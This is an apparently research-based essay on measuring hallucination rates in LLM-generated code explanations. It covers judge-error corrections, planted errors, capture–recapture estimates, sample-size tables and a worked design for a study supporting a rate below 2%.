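A team that has 200 human-labelled cases could simply count the hallucinations in them. Lee and colleagues work out when adding a judge is worthwhile. They assume a large labelled sample, unlimited judged cases, and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both must then exceed about 85% in the most favourable case, where half the answers are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, their formula requires about 96%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models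 answered better, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The formula divides by *s* − *f*, a measure of judge quality known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound and hallucinated explanations equally often. The variance grows with 1/J², so halving J roughly doubles the width of the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme example from a benchmark of exam questions. Mistral Large had a J of only about 0.09 when it judged another model's biology answers, and the interval for that model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low.

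When hallucinations are rare, errors in the false-alarm rate *f* distort the estimate much more than errors in *s*. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that an error in *s* does *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much harm as an equal error in *f*. At a true rate of 5%, an error in *f* therefore distorts the estimate 19 times as much as the same error in *s*. They estimate all three quantities together, keeping *s* and *f* within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates more stable. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best standard methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

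Ravikumar (2026) ran into this instability in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a study of LLMs that recommend products. An LLM judge decided whether each recommended title was a hallucination, meaning that it wasn't in the catalogue. For films, the raw hallucination rates of four models ranged from 0.6% to 2.7%. After the correction, three of the four rates were below zero, so Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

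The published figures suggest that a single false alarm made three of the four corrected rates negative. They imply that the judge made one mistake on 43 hand-labelled film titles, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue. This puts *f* at 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four raw rates, and the formula gives a negative answer whenever *r* is below *f*. Ravikumar instead blames a shortage of labels, because only three of the labelled titles were missing from the catalogue. More titles from outside the catalogue would have improved the estimate of *s*, but the three rates would still have been negative.

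The choice of checker can matter more than the correction. In a labelled sample of toy recommendations, a person found 48.9% of the titles in Amazon's catalogue. A widely used text-matching rule accepted 93.8%, because it counted a short catalogue entry as a match for any longer title that contained its words. The hallucination rate would therefore be 51% by the manual check and 6% by the text-matching rule.

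*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error instead of dividing by J. Suppose a judge flags 25% of all explanations. In a random sample that people have also labelled, the judge flags 24% and the people find hallucinations in 11%. The judge's rate is 13 points too high on that sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 25% minus 13 points, or 12%.

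In simulations with a judge that was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best alternatives, which included a refined version of this method. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the cases, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for the best alternatives.

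Prediction-powered inference needs labelled cases that resemble the rest, including in their hallucination rate. Lee and colleagues show that the older Rogan–Gladen correction works even if the rates differ, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often in the labelled and unlabelled cases. The IBM team deliberately overrepresented bad explanations in its 30 test samples, so those samples can't be used for prediction-powered inference. They could be used for Rogan–Gladen, but only if the planted hallucinations were as hard to catch as natural ones.

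### When the judge flags nothing

No correction can fix the results of a judge that never flags an error. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass/fail check flagged no failures, but a person who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

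With *r* = 0, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. Dividing the upper bound by the sensitivity doesn't help either, because the check caught none of the 23 defects. A rate at or near zero from an automatic check is therefore weak evidence of the true rate, unless human-labelled cases show what share of defects the check would have caught.

Errors got through in this study because the company hadn't connected the LLM judge's scores to the pass-or-fail check. The judge scored every conversation, but the check failed one only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and all 220 passed. The judge also had no suitable category for most of the problems it noted. It wrote 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, and 113 of them ended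 up under "brand voice".

Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence that a reported zero can be meaningless, but much weaker evidence that LLM judges can't detect such defects. They studied one product, didn't measure how often the check would fail a sound conversation, and relied on a single analyst to identify the 23 defects. The analyst probably missed some defects too. When two people independently labelled another 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

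A questionnaire for developers can hide errors in the same way. If its only questions are whether an insight is useful and accurate, a maintainer who notices a plausible but unsupported reason may have nowhere to report it.

### Correcting for both problems

Kim and colleagues' study of AI reviewers shows how to handle an imperfect judge and related cases together. To measure how often an AI reviewer and a human reviewer make the same criticism of a paper, they needed to compare 23,642 pairs of criticisms. This was too many to do by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

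They measured the judge on 164 pairs with known answers. It recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. The judge found a match in 7.5% of the human–AI pairs, and the correction lowers this to 5.1%:

(0.075 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032) = 0.051

To get an interval, Kim and colleagues drew 82 papers at random from their 82, allowing repeats, and kept all the pairs from each paper they drew. They also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from having only 70 and 94 labelled pairs. They then recalculated the corrected rate, repeated the whole process 10,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

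The interval runs from 0.3% to 9.0%. Treating all 23,642 pairs as independent and the judge as perfect would have given 7.2% to 7.8%, which looks far more precise but excludes the corrected estimate.

As in the recommender study, the correction matters most when the rate is low. It reduces the overlap from 6.0% to 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers, but raises it only from 20.7% to 20.9% for pairs of AI reviewers. The result for human pairs is also the least certain, because none of the 164 labelled pairs were human pairs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the judge's error rates carry over to them.

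This procedure wouldn't have worked for the IBM study, because redrawing six repositories that each had no hallucinations would give zero every time. When a study finds no hallucinations, the values of *s* and ρ have to come from elsewhere.

### What no formula repairs

All of these corrections assume that the cases in a study are a fair sample of the cases that matter. The IBM study's six repositories may not be a fair sample of software projects. Suppose a fifth of the code that developers will ask about is old code with almost no written history, and a study included none of it. The study would put no limit on the hallucination rate for that fifth. With a bound of 4.9% for the rest, the overall rate could be as high as 0.8 × 4.9% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 24%. The real rate would probably be much lower, but only a study that included such code could show that.

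A result also applies only to the system that produced it. If a team changes the model or the prompt, both the hallucination rate and the judge's ability to spot hallucinations may change. In Fiedler's biology example, the same judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a correction that used one set of labelled answers for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 49 to 19 points behind. In mathematics, where the two models had closer J values and almost equal accuracy, the same correction still put one of them 9 points behind. A team that replaces its model therefore needs new human labels as well as a new round of judging.

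Finally, the developers of a system often choose the cases they test it on. Even without intending to favor the system, they may pick projects they know well, which tend to be the ones they used while adjusting the prompt, and the system will then look better than it would on unfamiliar code. The choice of cases can also make a system look worse. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used difficult conversations, so their check might miss a smaller share of the defects in ordinary orders. A confidence interval does not account for who picked the cases, yet the clean result in Das and colleagues' tests did not hold up on an outside expert's questions.

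## What can a small study establish, and how should it be designed?

One verified hallucination proves that a system hallucinates. If a single maintainer in Nevo and colleagues' study had found one, the team could not have called its insights free from hallucinations, however few it had checked. The rate would still have been uncertain, since one hallucination in 20 insights is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 25%.

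Small samples are also good at exposing common faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of explanations, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* independent explanations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of explanations with the fault | 5 checked | 20 checked | 60 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |

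A team that reads 20 explanations will probably find a fault that affects one in ten, but probably not one that affects one in a hundred. The IBM study worked well for finding faults, as it showed that some insights overemphasised minor details from pull requests.

The table gives the chance that a fault appears, not the chance that somebody notices it. If checkers catch only 61% of cases, the chance that somebody notices the fault is 72% rather than 88%.

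### The five-user rule

Usability testers, who watch people use a product to find flaws in its design, have argued about small samples for decades. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) applied the same formula to people instead of explanations. Across many projects, one user revealed 31% of a design's problems on average, so five users should reveal about 85%.

Nielsen knew that finding nearly all the problems in a design would take at least 15 users. He recommended splitting them into three tests of five and improving the design after each test, because the purpose was to fix problems rather than document them all.

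Critics found that five users often reveal much less. Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough* describes a test in which 18 people shopped for CDs on a music website. They ran into 247 obstacles, and some serious ones appeared only with the later users. The first five users found 35% of the problems, which probably means 35% of the 247. The testers estimated that the site had 600 or more problems in total. If the first five users had found 35% of those, each later user would have added fewer than three new ones, but Perfetti reports more than five. The first five users therefore probably found no more than about 14% of the estimated total.

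Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

The formula overestimates the share of problems found when some problems are much harder to find than others. Suppose each user has a 60% chance of finding each obvious problem and a 2% chance of finding each obscure one, with equal numbers of both. The average is still 31%, but five users would find only 54% of the problems, and 15 users would find 63%.

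The rule is easy to misapply to explanations, because adding readers doesn't increase the number of explanations tested. If each developer has a 49% chance of noticing a particular hallucination, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five developers reading the same insight will catch it, but they learn nothing about the insights they didn't read. If the hallucination is as deceptive as the worst assertion in Kaufman and colleagues' study, which only 10% of programmers recognised as wrong, the chance falls to 41%.

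### Detecting a strong preference

A dozen developers can be enough to show that people prefer one kind of explanation to another. If they had no preference, each choice would be like a coin toss. A split of 10 to 2 or wider, in either direction, would then happen about 4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% cut-off. A split of 9 to 3 or wider would happen 15% of the time.

Such a test can reliably detect only large preferences. If 90% of developers prefer the new explanations, there is an 89% chance that at least 10 in a sample of 12 will vote for them. If 65% prefer them, the chance is 15%.

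In *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners wrote explanations for app users, some by hand and some with an LLM-based writing tool. Another 17 people compared 12 pairs of these explanations. Fourteen chose the tool-supported version more often, one chose the manual version more often, and two were roughly even. Excluding those two, the 14-to-1 split has a p-value of about 0.001.

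However, the tool-supported version won in only 9 of the 12 pairs (p = 0.15). The study is therefore strong evidence that people preferred the tool-supported versions of these explanations, but weaker evidence that they would prefer such versions of new ones. The practitioners also wrote 24.4% faster on average with the tool, but with only six of them, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). As with any rating, people's satisfaction with the wording doesn't show that an explanation helped them.

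### Planting known errors

A team can measure its checkers' sensitivity by planting errors among the explanations. If the checkers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their sensitivity is probably between 68% and 99%.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a 2026 study of AI reviewers, planted several types of error in scientific manuscripts. Its examples of changing a number, strengthening a claim beyond the evidence, and reversing a conclusion would also work for code explanations. For the leap-year function, a team could write that the special case applies to 1800, that every imported date depends on it, or that it makes the function return False. The team should also invent some plausible reasons, because reasons are what a system explaining the purpose of code is most likely to get wrong.

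The mix of errors matters because checkers find some types much more easily than others. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one AI reviewer caught 35% of the planted errors about experiments but only 10% of those in reasoning. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the reviewer's comment identified that error. A team checking explanations should do the same, because otherwise a checker who objects to the wrong sentence will be credited with finding the error.

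Checkers shouldn't be told how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors in a passage rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when researchers gave it the number, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did get better at identifying errors when given the number, but a checker in real use won't have that information.

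The team can also make the test more realistic by including real hallucinations from earlier versions of the system or from explanations its filter rejected. The rejected ones may be relatively easy to spot, since an LLM judge already caught them, so it's safer to use several sources.

### Asking for a verdict on each claim

A checker who answers only "Is this explanation accurate?" may overlook a false detail in a mostly correct paragraph. It is better to split the explanation into claims and ask for a verdict and supporting evidence for each one. The form can also separate groundedness from truth. Suppose an explanation of the leap-year function makes these three claims:

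| Claim | Does the supplied material support it? | Evidence | Is it true now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function returns True for 1900 | Yes | The first two lines of the function body | Yes |
| Accounting imports its old spreadsheets every month | Yes | The pull request | No, the imports have stopped |
| Auditors open the old files once a year | No | None | Yes |

Anyone with the code and the pull request can fill in the middle columns, but the last column requires someone who knows the project. The explanation contains one hallucination and one outdated claim, which a single question about accuracy would not distinguish.

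The team should split the explanations into claims before the checkers see them. *Mycelium* (2026) points out that results for individual claims depend on the method used to divide the text and combine the verdicts.

Someone also has to check the evidence. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts from publications and asked an LLM to check it. The LLM flagged only one of ten wrong dates. It missed every error created by swapping columns or rows, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

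### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Two people who check the same explanations independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. Software engineers began applying the method to code and document inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

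Suppose one checker finds 6 hallucinations, another finds 5, and 3 of these are the same. The second checker found half of the first checker's 6, so they probably find about half of all hallucinations. If their 5 are half of the total, there are about 10:

total = (6 × 5) / 3 = 10

The checkers found 8 different hallucinations between them, so about 2 remain. A version by Chapman, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 9.5:

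total = (6 + 1)(5 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 = 9.5

*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six such methods in simulated inspections of code with 30 defects. Chapman's method worked best for deciding whether to inspect the code again. But an estimate may be accurate enough for that decision and too inaccurate for reporting an error rate. In one of the paper's examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and the method estimates a total of 24. Both totals imply that the inspectors found more than the required 57%, so the decision to stop is correct. But the estimate implies that 4 defects remain, when 10 do.

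Estimates from real inspections also tend to be too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) found that they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. One reason the estimates are low is that people tend to find the same easy errors. If a set of insights contains six obvious hallucinations that both checkers catch and four subtle ones that both miss, the estimated total is six instead of ten.

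The estimate can also be too high if the checkers look for different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs, so pairing a maintainer with an LLM judge could produce very little overlap even if few errors remain. False alarms also inflate the estimate. In the first example, if one of the errors reported only by the second checker were a false alarm, removing it would lower the estimated total from 10 to 8.

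Capture–recapture gives no information when both checkers find no errors. The basic formula then divides zero by zero, and Chapman's version gives zero however many errors they missed. A study with a clean result therefore needs planted errors to show what the checkers could have missed.

### Hiding the source and including wrong explanations

Checkers may be more lenient or more suspicious if they know which system wrote an explanation. Hossain and colleagues avoided this in their comparison of two interfaces for reviewing AI explanations by giving the interfaces neutral labels, varying the order, and not disclosing which model had written the explanations. This would be harder in a study like IBM's, because an insight that cites pull requests is easy to distinguish from one based only on the code. The team could remove the citations from the text and give checkers the sources for every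 explanation.

Random assignment also needs to be checked. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) discovered afterwards that their software had shuffled the tasks unevenly. Some code changes appeared more often with one type of explanation than another, so some of the differences they found may come from the code changes rather than the explanations.

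Their study also shows why researchers should include wrong explanations. They asked 34 people to accept or reject nine code changes with the help of AI recommendations:

| What participants saw | Average trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

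Every recommendation matched the project's real decision, so the study couldn't test whether the explanations helped people reject bad advice. The people who agreed with the AI 89% of the time may have understood the reasons, or may have been willing to accept any recommendation that came with reasons. The gap between 89% and 77% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

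Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues recommend that a future study pair each of the three levels of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations. For the leap-year function, the AI could recommend keeping the two lines for 1900 or, wrongly, deleting them. A helpful explanation would make developers more likely to accept the correct recommendation and less likely to accept the wrong one. An explanation that made them more likely to accept both would be persuasive without being helpful. This design has six conditions instead of three and would need more than 34 participants.

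### A study that could support a rate below 2%

Suppose a team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of its system's insights contain a hallucination. If checkers missed nothing and the insights were unrelated, 149 clean insights would be enough. A realistic study needs more:

| Part of the study | Plan |
|---|---|
| Repositories | 100, chosen at random from those where developers will use the system |
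| Insights | 300, three from each repository |
| Planted errors | 60, each in an insight about an additional snippet |
| Checkers | Two for each insight, working independently with the code and history in front of them |
| Disputes | A third person decides whether each flag is correct |
| Requirement for success | No confirmed hallucinations, and at least 51 of the 60 planted errors caught |
| Checking time | 36 hours, at three minutes per insight for each checker |

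Before starting, the team fixes the model, the prompt and the definition of a hallucination. It draws snippets at random until the system has shown three insights for each repository, and records how many insights the system's filter withheld. The planted errors go through the same process as everything else, so an error counts as caught only if at least one checker flags it and the third person agrees.

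Suppose the checkers find no hallucinations and catch 54 of the planted errors. If insights from the same repository have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 insights carry as much information as 250 independent ones. The lowest sensitivity compatible with catching 54 of 60 is 79.5%. The upper bound is then

(1 − 0.025^(1/250)) / 0.795 = 1.8%

Using 0.025 here, and the same chance of error for the sensitivity, keeps the overall confidence at 95%.

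The number of repositories has a large effect on the bound. If the team took 30 insights from each of ten repositories, the bound would be 5.9% for the same amount of checking. The bound also depends on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the bound for the original plan would be 2.1%, which is slightly too high.

The checkers may be the study's weak point. Two people who each independently catch 61% of errors would together catch about 85%, or 51 of 60, which only just meets the requirement. A third checker would raise this to 94% but add 18 hours.

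Even if 0.5% of the system's insights contain a hallucination and the checkers catch 90% of them, the study has only about a 26% chance of finding none. A team that expects to find one could instead plan for 420 insights from 140 repositories. That plan would allow one confirmed hallucination if the checkers again caught 54 planted errors. The team has to choose its plan before seeing the results.

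The three-minute estimate comes from Nguyen Tung and colleagues' study of bug-fix explanations. Participants in the code review study took about two and a half minutes per change, and those in Hossain and colleagues' study looked at about six explanations in ten minutes. Checking every claim against its evidence could take longer. At six minutes per insight, the planned study would take 72 hours.

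If the study succeeds, the team could publish this:

> "Checkers found no hallucinations in 300 insights from 100 randomly chosen repositories, and caught 54 of 60 planted errors. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 within repositories, we estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of insights contain a hallucination."

### Rewriting the IBM claim

A report of zero hallucinations should include the number of cases. "0 of 40 insights" is more informative than "0%" because readers can calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound of 7.2% on the hallucination rate, assuming the checkers missed nothing and the insights were independent. The report should also include the definition of a hallucination, how the team chose the cases, and who checked them and with what evidence. It should give the number of planted errors the checkers caught, or note that nobody measured this.

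Instead of stating in their abstract that the insights "are free from hallucinations", Nevo and colleagues could have written this, with the actual number in place of N:

> "Maintainers of six repositories reviewed N insights about randomly chosen snippets and reported no hallucinations. We did not measure how many they might have missed."

The results section could add the upper bound, with its assumptions.

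The team could have supported a stronger claim by planting errors for the maintainers to find, as it had done for its LLM judge. If it had planted one error in each of the six repositories and the maintainers had caught all six, a sensitivity below 61% would have been unlikely. If the maintainers had missed several, the team would have known not to rely on the clean result.

### How much checking is worthwhile?

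A pilot with about 20 explanations is enough to find common faults or decide whether an idea deserves more work. It can also reveal problems with the study itself. When Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues ran a pilot with five people, completion times ranged from under 5 minutes to over 50. They suspected that some participants were barely reading the code, so in the main study they required everyone to give a reason for each decision.

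Testing a system in several small rounds and improving it after each one is a sensible way to develop it, as Nielsen argued for websites. But the results can't simply be added together at the end, because 20 clean insights from each of three versions are not equivalent to 60 from the final version.

A team needs a larger labelled sample if it wants to publish a rate, choose between two good systems, or let developers act on explanations without checking them. The right size depends on the question. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) studied hallucinations in LLM-based bug repair and sampled enough cases from each group for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which takes about 96 cases when the group is large. That margin is reasonable for learning which kinds of hallucination are common, but too wide to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 5%.

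Measuring a low rate takes far more work. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers and found hallucinations in 20 (1.7%). Even with that many reviews, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 2.6%. A team comparing two systems would need about 2,300 explanations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hallucination rates of 2% and 1%.

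For rarer errors, or a system that changes often, it makes more sense to keep checking after release. A team could check 25 randomly chosen explanations a month, with a few planted errors among them, rather than wait for complaints. If 1% of explanations contained a hallucination and the checkers caught 80% of those, the team would have a 91% chance of finding at least one within a year. Monthly checks of this size are too slow to catch a sudden decline after a model update, so the team should also run a larger check after each update.

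The harm an error can cause matters as much as its frequency. If a developer reads an insight out of curiosity and can easily check the pull request, a pilot and some monitoring may be enough. If an AI agent will delete code because an explanation describes it as obsolete, even a 2% error rate could be too high, and someone should verify the reason before each deletion.
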